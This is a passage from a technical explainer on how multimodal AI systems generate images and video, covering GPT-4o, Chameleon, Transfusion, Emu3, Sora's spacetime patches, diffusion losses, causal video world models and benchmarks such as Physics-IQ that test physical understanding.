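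These fixes deal better with the first drawback than with the second. If every patch gets the same number of codes, the transformer still does as much work on the sky as on the sign, although there are fewer codes in total. The diffusion decoder also departs from the idea of using one network for everything. This design resembles the version of DALL-E 2 with an autoregressive prior, which OpenAI tested and rejected in 2022. The main difference is that the prior would now be a large language model predicting a detailed sequence, whereas DALL-E 2's prior produced a single CLIP vector.

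### What improved over DALL-E 3

DALL-E 3 was also part of a chain of models, since it generated images from prompts that GPT-4 had written. The newsletter Interconnects points out that this made errors hard to trace. If a user asked for a picture without elephants and got elephants, either model might have caused the error.

OpenAI says GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Its example is a grid of 16 items, including a blue star, an orange cat in a black baseball cap and the word "OpenAI" in cursive. GPT-4o also did better than DALL-E 3 on GenEval, an outside test that uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) reports a score of 0.84 for GPT-4o, and DALL-E 3 scores 0.67.

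The most visible improvement was in the text that appears in pictures. Betker and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 3 misspelled words because its text encoder received whole words as tokens, so the image model had to work out the letters. GPT-4o's text tokens are also words or pieces of words, so putting text and images in one sequence can't fully explain the improvement. Model size, training data and post-training probably contributed.

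GPT-4o also changed image editing. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user uploads a photograph of a cat and asks the model to add a detective hat and a monocle, turn the picture into a scene from a video game, and then widen the view. The model keeps the cat recognizable because the earlier pictures are still in its context. If it worked only from text, the text would have to describe every marking on the cat's fur to keep the cat the same from one version to the next.

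OpenAI chose many of its examples from several attempts. The 16-object grid was the best of five, the street signs the best of about eight, and the triangular wheels the best of about 16. When Willison uploaded a selfie and asked for a bear to be added, the model added a convincing bear but also mangled the lettering on his T-shirt and gave him a second earbud. OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes cropped posters too tightly and that an image could take up to a minute to generate.

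### What outsiders infer about the decoder

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL-E, "a diffusion model", with GPT-4o's image generation, "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". This establishes that the transformer predicts image tokens in sequence, but not how those tokens become pixels. Everything outsiders have written about that step is inference.

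Most of them guess that a diffusion model does it. Interconnects suggests that GPT-4o first produces a rough image patch by patch, which a diffusion model then uses as its starting point instead of pure noise. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, *GPT-ImgEval* argues for a diffusion decoder, citing the variety of textures, the natural scenes and the diagram on the whiteboard. It also uses a classifier trained to distinguish images made with a diffusion decoder from those made by next-scale prediction, a rival design that draws a coarse picture and refines it. The classifier put GPT-4o's images in the diffusion group. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o uses diffusion at some stage, but the classifier could only choose between these two designs, so it couldn't have identified a third. A diffusion model used only to sharpen finished pictures might also leave similar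 traces.

### Open models: one loss for everything

Researchers outside OpenAI have published models that show the main options in detail. Meta's *Chameleon*, released in May 2024, three days after GPT-4o, is the closest of these to the whiteboard's opening proposal. Its tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192. The team added these codes to the text vocabulary as if they were new words, and trained a single transformer to predict the next token, whether text or image. A special token marks where an image begins, so the model can generate one in the middle of a paragraph.

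Chameleon was difficult to train because its internal signals kept growing. Text and images share all of the model's weights, and the team found that they competed by making their signals larger. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, doesn't stop scores from drifting upwards, because it gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. Late in training, the numbers became too large for the computer's number format and the loss rose sharply. The team limited the growth by rescaling the queries and keys in each attention layer, and for its larger model it also had to move the normalization steps.

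Human judges compared mixed text-and-image answers from the single 34-billion-parameter Chameleon model with answers from GPT-4 with vision, for which DALL-E 3 drew the pictures from captions. Chameleon's win rate was 51.6%, counting each tie as half a win, so the two systems were nearly even. Chameleon's tokenizer was a clear weakness. It did a poor job of reproducing images that contained a lot of text, which limited how well the model could read them.

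### Open models: two losses in one network

*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), also from Meta, introduced the method that Tong and colleagues later used. It avoids turning images into codes. An autoencoder compresses a 256 × 256 image into 256 patches, each a list of continuous numbers, and these go into the same transformer as the text. The network learns text by next-token prediction and images by diffusion, with noise on all the patches of an image at once. The two losses are simply added:

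L = L(text) + 5 × L(diffusion)

Attention also differs, in that the patches of an image can all draw on one another, while a word can draw only on what came before it. To answer a request, the model writes word by word until it produces the token that opens an image. It then adds a block of pure noise to the sequence, turns it into an image by removing the noise over many steps, and goes back to writing.

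Zhou and colleagues trained Transfusion and Chameleon-style models on the same data with the same amount of computing. With 7 billion parameters, Transfusion had an image error (FID) of 16.8, compared with 29.6 for the Chameleon design. They estimate that Transfusion needed one thirty-fourth of the computing to reach the same FID. It also needed only about 50–60% of the computing to predict text equally well, although both designs learned text the same way. The researchers suggest that diffusion uses less of the network's capacity than predicting image codes, which leaves more for language. After longer training, Transfusion scored 0.63 on GenEval, compared with 0.52 for DALL-E 2.

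*Emu3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, reached the opposite conclusion and is subtitled "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need". Its tokenizer uses 4,096 codes for a 512 × 512 image, four times as many as Chameleon's. The same number of codes can represent four frames of video, because the tokenizer compresses time as well as space. A transformer with 8 billion parameters predicts text, images and video as one sequence, and it can extend a video clip by continuing the sequence.

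| Task | Emu3 | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, human ratings | 70.0 | 66.9 (SDXL, diffusion) |
| Answering questions about images, average of 12 tests | 62.1 | 61.6 (LLaVA-1.6, with a CLIP encoder) |
| Video generation, VBench score | 81.0 | 79.6 (OpenSora 1.2, diffusion) |

These narrow leads show that next-token prediction could compete in all three tasks, but not that it is the better method. *Transfusion* is stronger evidence on the choice of training goal because Zhou and colleagues held model size and data equal, while Emu3 differed in both from the models it was compared with. However, the *Transfusion* result applies to the tokenizers of the time, and Emu3's finer codes may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results. After pretraining, Wang and colleagues also trained Emu3 further into two separate models, one for generating and one for answering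 questions.

### Predicting the next scale

Both Chameleon and Emu3 predict an image row by row, although nothing in a picture makes the top left corner come first. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) changed the order. Their tokenizer represents a 256 × 256 image as ten grids of codes, from 1 × 1 up to 16 × 16, with each grid adding detail to the ones before it. If r₁ to r₁₀ are the grids, the model learns

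p(r₁, …, r₁₀) = p(r₁) × p(r₂ | r₁) × … × p(r₁₀ | r₁, …, r₉)

This again uses the chain rule, with a whole grid as the unit. The model predicts all the codes in a grid at once, so it generates 680 codes in ten steps.

On ImageNet, the researchers reduced FID from 18.65 for a row-by-row model to 1.73 and made generation about 20 times faster. DiT, a diffusion transformer of the kind that Sora uses, scored 2.27. Changing the order alone reduced FID from 18.65 to 5.22 at about the same model size, and the rest of the improvement came from other changes, including a model nearly ten times larger. The loss also fell along a power law as the models grew. These models generated images from a given ImageNet category and neither took captions nor produced text, so the results don't show how well the method would work inside a language model.

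| Design | What stands for an image | Training goal for images | Passes through the transformer per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 1,024 codes (512 × 512) | Next token | 1,024 |
| Emu3 | 4,096 codes (512 × 512) | Next token | 4,096 |
| Transfusion | 256 continuous patches (256 × 256) | Diffusion | One per denoising step |
| Next-scale prediction | 680 codes in ten grids (256 × 256) | Next grid | 10 |

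All of these designs have had successors. *Infinity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used next-scale prediction to generate images from captions. It produced a 1,024 × 1,024 image in 0.8 seconds and scored 0.73 on GenEval. Like Transfusion, ByteDance's BAGEL (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, 2025) uses next-token prediction for text and a form of diffusion for images. It scored 0.82 on GenEval, close to GPT-4o's score. BAGEL reached 85% of its best score on image understanding after about 0.18 trillion training tokens and on image generation after 0.68 trillion, but on edits that required reasoning only after 3.6 trillion.

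*Emu3.5* (2025) scaled next-token prediction to 34 billion parameters and more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. Further training then taught the model to predict many image tokens at once, which made image generation about 20 times faster. The paper reports results comparable to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Next-token prediction therefore remained a competitive way to train such models, although generating images one token at a time was slow.

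Designers disagree about how much one network should do to handle sound. *AR-Omni* (2026) uses a single autoregressive model to turn any modality into any other. *OmniVChat* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni as having two parts, a "Thinker" that generates text and a "Talker" that produces audio tokens. ByteDance's SeedRealtime feeds vision and sound directly into the language model, which can listen and speak at the same time.

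### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI has since returned to using specialised models for different tasks. It followed GPT-4o's image generation with GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this model as up to four times faster. Images 2.0 followed in April 2026, with a thinking mode that can reason about a request, search the web and produce several images from one prompt, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

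Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that the model of that name led its nearest competitor by 242 Elo points on LM Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous results. A lead of that size means winning about 80% of direct comparisons. The article also reports that an OpenAI researcher declined to say whether the model uses diffusion or next-token prediction, so the little that OpenAI disclosed about how GPT-4o makes images may not apply to later models.

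Two updates since then have mainly improved speed and control. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promised up to 50% less waiting and edits that leave the rest of a picture unchanged. In November, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced short animations and reported usage of 4 billion images a week.

Voice shows more clearly why OpenAI moved away from one model. GPT-4o understood and produced speech directly, but a small separate model, the turn detector, still had to decide when the user had finished. When the detector guessed wrong, GPT-4o interrupted the user or replied late. Its replacement, GPT-Live, avoids this by listening and speaking at the same time (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*). When a question needs deeper reasoning or a web search, GPT-Live passes it to a larger model such as GPT-5.5 and keeps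 the conversation going until the answer arrives.

It is hard for one network to produce speech on time when reasoning may take many seconds. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers that OpenAI released in May 2026, took 1.12 seconds to begin speaking with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. Unlike in the chain of 2023, the model that talks in the new arrangement works directly with sound and can respond to tone.

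GPT-6 Astra doesn't handle sound, and OpenAI lists both audio and video as "not supported". It also writes only text, so it handles fewer kinds of input and output than OpenAI announced for GPT-4o in 2024, although it is far more capable. Its image understanding has improved a great deal. In OpenAI's launch results, it scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a computer screen, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On transcribing printed scores of string quartets, the result rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's flagship now uses vision mainly to read documents and operate computers, while other models produce images and speech.

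## How does Sora turn video into a sequence?

GPT-4o could accept video but not generate it. OpenAI built a separate model, Sora, to generate video and previewed it in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out. Sora's designers took the idea of tokens from language models. In the technical report, they point out that tokens let one network learn from code, mathematics and many human languages, and they wanted an equally general unit for pictures and video. OpenAI published an outline of the method but not the model's size or detailed design.

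### From pixels to patches

The outline has five steps:

1. A compression network turns a clip into a smaller grid of numbers, with fewer steps in time as well as less height and width.
2. The system cuts this grid into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. Each patch is one token.
3. A transformer learns to recover the clean patches from noisy ones, with a caption as a guide.
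4. To make a new video, the transformer turns a grid of pure noise into clean patches, working on all of them together.
5. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

Bill Peebles, who leads the Sora team, told Sequoia Capital that such a network predicts the noise, while the technical report says it predicts the clean patches. The two descriptions are compatible because the mixing formula given earlier, xₜ = a·x₀ + b·ε, lets us calculate the clean video x₀ from the mixture xₜ and the noise ε.

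OpenAI has not published Sora's compression factors, so the example below assumes that the network shrinks width and height by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and that each patch covers 2 × 2 positions of the compressed grid at one time step.

| Stage | Width × height × time | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds of video at 24 frames per second | 1,280 × 720 × 120 | 331.8 million colour values |
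| After compression | 160 × 90 × 30 | 432,000 grid positions |
| After cutting into patches | 80 × 45 × 30 | 108,000 tokens |

Each token then stands for an area of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames. A full minute would take about 1.3 million tokens, 12 times as many as a five-second clip. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons in each attention operation would rise 144-fold, from about 12 billion to 1.7 trillion. The amount of computation may be one reason why OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute in February 2024 but limited the product it released that December to 20 seconds.

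### Shapes and captions

Earlier video models usually trained on clips cut to one standard size, such as four seconds at 256 × 256 pixels. OpenAI trained Sora on videos in their original lengths and shapes, and on still images, which it treated as single-frame videos. Sora's output takes the shape of the grid of noise it starts from, so one model can make widescreen video, vertical video for phones, and stills of up to 2,048 × 2,048 pixels.

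OpenAI compared Sora, which was trained on videos in their original aspect ratios, with a version trained on square crops. The second version sometimes generated videos with the main subject partly out of frame. A model trained on cropped videos reproduces the effects of cropping, so keeping the original aspect ratios removed this flaw.

Like DALL-E 3, Sora was trained on detailed machine-written captions and uses GPT to expand users' prompts. OpenAI reports that the captions improved overall quality and how well the videos matched their prompts, but gives no figures.

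### What more computing bought

OpenAI illustrated the effect of scale with three samples, made with a base amount of training compute, 4 times as much and 32 times as much. The prompt and the random starting noise were the same for all three. OpenAI says that quality "improves markedly", but it gives no loss curve or score, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the improvement was slowing. It also doesn't show whether the extra compute went into a larger model or longer training. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood* points out that earlier work on diffusion transformers had found that either one helps. The better evidence for predictable scaling in video comes from the much smaller diffusion models discussed earlier, which have published losses.

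The researchers also list abilities that nobody built in. When the camera moves, people and objects keep consistent positions in three-dimensional space. Objects often persist while hidden or out of frame. A painter's strokes stay on the canvas, and a man who eats a burger leaves bite marks. If a prompt mentions Minecraft, Sora generates the game's world and a player moving through it.

OpenAI calls these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". Establishing this would require measuring each ability at several scales, and OpenAI published no such measurements. Peebles later said that object permanence emerged in Sora once training compute passed a critical amount, but he did not say how much.

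Sora's acknowledged failures overlap with its listed abilities. It did not model shattering glass accurately, and food did not always change when somebody ate it, although one sample showed a bitten burger. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and long clips could become incoherent. Selected samples show that a model can do something but not how often it does, so the systematic tests of physical understanding in the next section matter more.

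### Does the diffusion loss measure surprise?

Although Sora does not predict the next token, its loss is closer to the surprise of a language model than it looks.

A next-token model gives an exact probability for a piece of data, while diffusion training gives a limit on it. Let λ = ln(a²/b²), which is high when there is little noise and low when there is a lot. Let ε̂ be the network's prediction of the noise ε. Then

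−ln p(x₀) ≤ ½ ∫ E‖ε̂ − ε‖² dλ + constant

where E averages over random draws of noise. The left side is the surprise at the data, in nats. The right side adds up the squared error over all noise levels, so better noise removal lowers the ceiling on surprise. The negative of the right side is known as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For a model like Sora, x₀ is the compressed video, so any detail lost in compression does not count.

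Engineers seldom minimize this sum as it stands. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that all the common diffusion losses are the same sum with a weight w(λ) on each noise level:

L = ½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε̂ − ε‖² dλ

They proved that if the weight never falls as the noise increases, minimizing the loss is equivalent to maximizing the bound on data with added noise. Several popular losses meet this condition, including flow matching, a widely used variant of diffusion, but the most common noise-prediction loss does not. OpenAI has not said how it weighted Sora's loss, so it is not publicly known whether that loss meets the condition.

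The weights usually favour high noise levels, where the network has to work out the overall composition, over low ones, where only fine detail is missing. The blog post *Diffusion language models* (2023) connects this with human perception, since our eyes are not very sensitive to the finest detail, and raises the possibility that the same weighting would be a handicap for language. For pictures it may be an advantage, because most of the loss in the pixel-prediction experiments of 2020 came from textures and exact shades, and a diffusion loss lets engineers devote less of the network's capacity to them. Sutskever's compression argument applies only loosely to diffusion, because the training favours good compression of large structures over details.

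### Coarse detail before fine

There is also a hidden order in diffusion. Dieleman explains it in the blog post *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024), building on an analysis by Rissanen and colleagues in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022). An image is a sum of patterns of different frequencies, where low frequencies are broad shapes and high frequencies are fine detail. In natural images, the power of a pattern with frequency f is roughly proportional to

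1 ÷ f^α, with α close to 2

so detail ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. Random noise has the same power at every frequency. A little noise therefore hides only the finest detail, and more noise hides larger and larger shapes. A model that reverses the process has to settle the broad shapes first and then add detail that fits them, which is approximately

p(image) = p(coarse) × p(medium | coarse) × p(fine | coarse, medium)

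This is the chain rule again, applied to levels of detail instead of words. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern in the compressed representations that modern image and video models use, so it is plausible that Sora works this way too.

Dieleman notes that the pattern holds on average over many images, and that neighbouring frequencies overlap so much that this is at best a loose version of what a language model does. The pattern fails for sound waves, whose power peaks at around 300 to 400 hertz instead of falling steadily.

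Diffusion also seems to work without the coarse-to-fine order. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) changed the noise so that it hid all frequencies at the same rate, and the model then generated coarse and fine detail together. They judged the results on par with ordinary diffusion. In one matched comparison, their version had lower image error on all three datasets, but in another it had higher error on two of them (10.4 against 6.6 on photographs of faces). The images were no larger than 128 × 128, so the result might not hold for video. But if diffusion works about as well without this order, the idea that it is really a form of next-token prediction does not explain its success.

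### Why Sora makes the whole clip at once

Sora differs most clearly from a language model in how it handles time, because it can extend a clip backward as easily as forward. OpenAI demonstrated this with three videos that have different beginnings but the same ending.

Peebles said that generating all the frames together avoids a problem in earlier systems, where quality could degrade or drift as a video went on. Every patch can also draw on every other, so the frames in which a dog walks behind a wall and those in which it comes out again can influence each other. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) credits "foresight of many frames at a time" with keeping a subject the same after it leaves the picture.

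*Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in a model that generates a five-second clip in 20 consecutive chunks. When the model received real video as the history for each chunk, picture quality stayed level, at 0.824 for the first chunk and 0.822 for the last. When it continued from its own output, quality fell to 0.592 by the end because errors in earlier chunks carried over into later ones.

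### Video in causal order

Generating a whole clip at once does not work for a game, because the model cannot finish the first frame without processing the last, and the last depends on keys the player has not yet pressed. A game needs a world model, which predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) identifies two properties that a world model needs and that large video models lack by default. It must generate frames in causal order, each from the past alone, and it must respond to what the user does.

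Researchers have therefore gone back to the chain rule and kept diffusion inside it. *OnlineWM* (2026) gives a typical formula:

p(z₁, …, z_N) = Πₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, aₜ, c)

where zₜ is the next chunk of compressed video, aₜ is the user's action and c is the text prompt. Diffusion produces each chunk, which in this model covers 16 frames. The chunk then becomes part of the fixed history, as a word does in a language model.

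*From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues at MIT and Adobe, 2024) reports a large gain in responsiveness. The team started with a conventional model that took 219 seconds to make 128 frames and showed none of them until it had finished. They used it to train a causal model, CausVid, that showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then produced about 9.4 per second. Some of that speed came from cutting the denoising steps from 50 to 4, not from the causal order.

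CausVid needed a whole-clip model as its teacher. Zheng and colleagues see this as a constraint, because a better causal model would first require a better teacher, and the teacher uses future frames that the student will never have. They trained a causal model without a teacher and tried to remove the cause of the drift. They hypothesized that training on real history teaches a model to copy details from the past even when it could work them out from the present. So they had the network predict each chunk twice, first with the history hidden and then with access to it. The second pass could only add a correction to the first.

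| Model (2 billion parameters, five-second clips) | VBench score |
|---|---|
| Whole clip at once | 77.28 |
| Causal | 71.14 |
| Causal, predicting the clean video directly | 72.41 |
| The same, with history used only for corrections | 77.09 |
| The same, with each frame compressed separately | 77.48 |

VBench rates how good a video looks and how well it matches the prompt. The last change helped because a typical video compressor encodes each frame partly from earlier ones, so an early error can spread to the end of the clip even if the transformer makes no mistakes.

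These results suggest that frame-by-frame generation does have the weakness Peebles described, but that the weakness is not inherent in the method. The evidence covers only five seconds of low-resolution video, while a game can last for hours. Whole-clip models still dominate the field.

The hybrids also make the original question more a matter of degree. Zheng and colleagues point out that changing the chunk size turns one kind of model into the other. With a single chunk as long as the clip, the model works like Sora. As the chunks get shorter, it comes closer to next-token prediction, although it still uses diffusion to generate each one.

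### Sora 2

According to its makers, Sora 2 is still a diffusion model. OpenAI released it in September 2025 with a social app that closed the following spring. The model added synchronized dialogue and sound effects, followed instructions across several shots, and could place a real person in a scene after a short recording, a feature with obvious potential for misuse. OpenAI also said that people and objects moved more realistically, for example in gymnastics routines.

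OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the first Sora "the GPT-1 moment for video" and suggested that Sora 2 might be the equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Peebles based the comparison partly on usability and mass adoption, and said that video would need a further breakthrough, comparable to GPT-4, before it was useful for science. The analogy is therefore a judgment about how useful the models had become, not a measured position on a scaling curve.

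The evidence released with Sora 2 was a set of sample clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) repeats the claim of more accurate physics but reports measurements only for the filters for unsafe content. OpenAI also did not separate the effect of scale from that of new methods. When asked whether Sora 2 was purely a result of scaling, Peebles first credited the long research since the original model, then said that its more intelligent characters came mostly from scale.

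OpenAI's favourite example is a missed basketball shot. Earlier models might make the ball jump into the hoop to match a prompt describing a successful shot, while in Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. OpenAI says this is because the model simulates a player who can fail while the ball still obeys physics. But real footage includes many missed shots, and a model could learn what they look like without learning mechanics that apply to unfamiliar objects.

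## Do models that predict video learn how the physical world works?

To find out whether a video model has learned mechanics or only what familiar events look like, researchers need to test it on cases where these two kinds of learning would lead it to generate different videos, such as a ball moving faster than any in the training data. They also need to agree on what a model must be able to do to count as a world model, which they haven't yet done.

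### What counts as a world model

The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a physical world model as a digital engine that simulates the world "according to intrinsic physical laws". *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes a narrower use of the term in reinforcement learning, for a learned model that works in a loop with an agent so that the agent can practise actions before taking them in the real world. A video generator usually has a prompt instead of an agent, which makes it hard to tell from the output whether the model has learned physics. If the prompt mentions a falling apple, the apple may fall only because the text says so.

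In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) define a world model precisely enough to test whether a network has learned it. The world model is a set of possible states and a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. For planets, the state is their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test a network, the researchers retrain it briefly on small new tasks whose answers depend only on the state. If it has learned the world model, it should then treat two inputs alike when they share a state, and usually differently when they don't.

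These definitions lead to different tests.

| What the model should do | How researchers test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what really happens next | Compare its video with film of a real experiment | Dominoes with a rubber duck in the way |
| Stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions | Use speeds, sizes or combinations missing from its training data | A ball slower than any in training |
| Use the underlying state on new tasks | Retrain it briefly on a related quantity | The force on a planet |
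| Predict the effects of actions | Let a robot plan with it | Moving an arm to match a photograph |

### Inside and outside the training range

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what Sora was trained on, so outsiders can't tell which scenes are new to it. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by simulating all their training videos. These showed coloured balls that moved at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell in a curve under gravity. They trained diffusion transformers of Sora's general design on 30,000 to 3 million of these clips. Each model received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, which are enough to work out every ball's speed, and had to generate the rest.

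In the constant-speed test, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. The simulator's own clips, measured the same way, had an error of 0.010, so the model was almost perfect. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times higher. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A model with 90 million parameters had an out-of-range error of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A larger model with 456 million parameters did no better.

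The researchers also trained models only on videos of slow and fast balls. When the first frames showed a ball moving at medium speed, it tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled the training clips, violating the law of inertia. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the slow and fast training speeds, the models predicted the speeds in between correctly. In collisions, too, errors were small for speeds surrounded by training examples and large for speeds beyond the outermost ones.

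Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, one model sometimes made a slow ball reverse mid-clip, apparently because the nearest match was moving the other way. To test which features make an example "close", the team trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests the object kept its colour and changed its shape. Similar comparisons showed that the models matched by colour first, then size, speed and shape.

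The models did much better at combining familiar things. In a second simulator, each clip contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, giving 70 possible combinations. The team kept ten combinations out of training and asked people to judge the clips the models generated of those ten.

| Combinations in training | Parameters | Clips of new combinations judged physically implausible |
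|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 24% |

Each combination came with 100,000 clips, so the amount of data grew along with its variety. But more data had not improved predictions for speeds outside the training range, which suggests that variety accounted for most of the gain.

These experiments are strong evidence that a model can predict video almost perfectly without learning a simple law behind it, but they are weaker evidence about Sora. If a model has trained only on balls within one range of speeds, its training data do little to favor the true law over any other rule that fits. Internet video covers most everyday speeds and materials, so a model trained on it may seldom have to go beyond them. Kang and colleagues answer that real scenes vary in too many ways at once (speed, viewpoint, background, the position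 of each joint in a robot's arm) for any dataset to cover them closely. Their results on combinations are somewhat encouraging here, because the best model had trained on most of the possible combinations but still had to handle new ones.

### Real experiments on film

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests commercial models on real physics, using 66 small experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. Each experiment was filmed twice from three angles, giving 396 eight-second videos. A model receives up to the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that opening segment, usually with a description of the scene, and has to generate the next five seconds. In one experiment, a row of dominoes topples towards a rubber duck in the middle of the row. Dominoes usually all fall, so a model that reproduces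 the common pattern will get this experiment wrong.

The researchers' score, called Physics-IQ, compares where, when and how much things move in the real and generated videos, and how closely the pixels match. The simplest part is

overlap = area with movement in both videos ÷ area with movement in either

If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 100 small squares and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Two takes of the same real experiment overlapped by only 0.68 on average, because small differences in friction or release change the result. The team therefore scaled the scores so that the agreement between two real takes equals 100.

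| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 |
| Lumiere | Several frames | 23.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet | One frame | 20.3 |
| Lumiere | One frame | 19.0 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | 14.8 |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | 13.0 |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 |

Sora's videos were the most realistic of the models tested but the least physically accurate. Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts video, pairs of real and generated clips and asked it which was generated. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely above chance, and 86.9% of the time for Lumiere with several frames. In one Runway Gen 3 video, each frame looks realistic but the sequence is physically impossible. In the real experiment, somebody lowers a burning match into a glass of water and the match goes out. In Runway's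 version, a candle appears as the match touches the water, and the match lights it.

The team found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across the eight entries. With so few entries, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have counted as significant, so the two may still be related. Sora's score also reflects more than physics, because it often cut to another shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and a cut changes nearly every pixel. The team expected the score to rise substantially once Sora followed that instruction.

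The most recent results come from *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the test. It found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 videos used for scoring and irrelevant movement in 59. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, when the brush rotated and the platform didn't. The team rewrote the prompts to describe the set-up and what starts the event without giving away the outcome, which also deals with the problem of the falling apple. They removed the irrelevant movement from the reference videos and gave every experiment equal weight.

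| Model | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

All six models started from a single frame. xAI's Grok Imagine Video led the verified test, but the study's highest score was 42.8, which an earlier version of Sora 2 got on the original test in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release. By December, Sora 2's score had dropped to 13.5. Its average pixel error rose more than eightfold between October and April, as it would if the camera were moving. The new prompts reduced unwanted camera movement and doubled its April score, so much of the decline probably has little to do with physics.

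On the original test, the best score from a single frame rose rapidly, from 22.8 in January 2025 to 42.8 that October, but was still far below the 100 set by real footage. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, which deducts points if a generated ball rolls off a table in a different but possible direction. The score also doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved. Rädsch and colleagues point out that another test, Morpheus, does, but only for objects whose paths a program can track, which rules out splashes and smoke.

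### Tasks nobody trained the model for

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most optimistic study of video models. Three of the researchers behind Physics-IQ, Swersky, Jaini and Geirhos, also worked on it. The paper argues that video models are becoming for vision what large language models are for text, single systems that people can prompt to do almost any task.

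The team at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and an instruction, and had it generate an eight-second video. They analysed 18,384 videos in all. For each of 62 tasks, they made 12 videos and judged by eye how many succeeded. The tasks ranged from finding edges and colouring old photographs to rolling a burrito, sorting numbers and removing objects from a pile in an order that kept it from collapsing. Several concerned physics, including buoyancy, air resistance, reflection and which things burn. For seven more tasks, they measured performance and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

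| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges, best of ten tries | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Outlining objects, best of ten | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up the right number of animals, best of ten | Up to 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes, within ten tries | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing a symmetrical pattern | Far ahead of both others | Veo 2 and Nano Banana |
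| Visual analogies with rotation or reflection | Below chance (33%) | Also below chance for Veo 2 |

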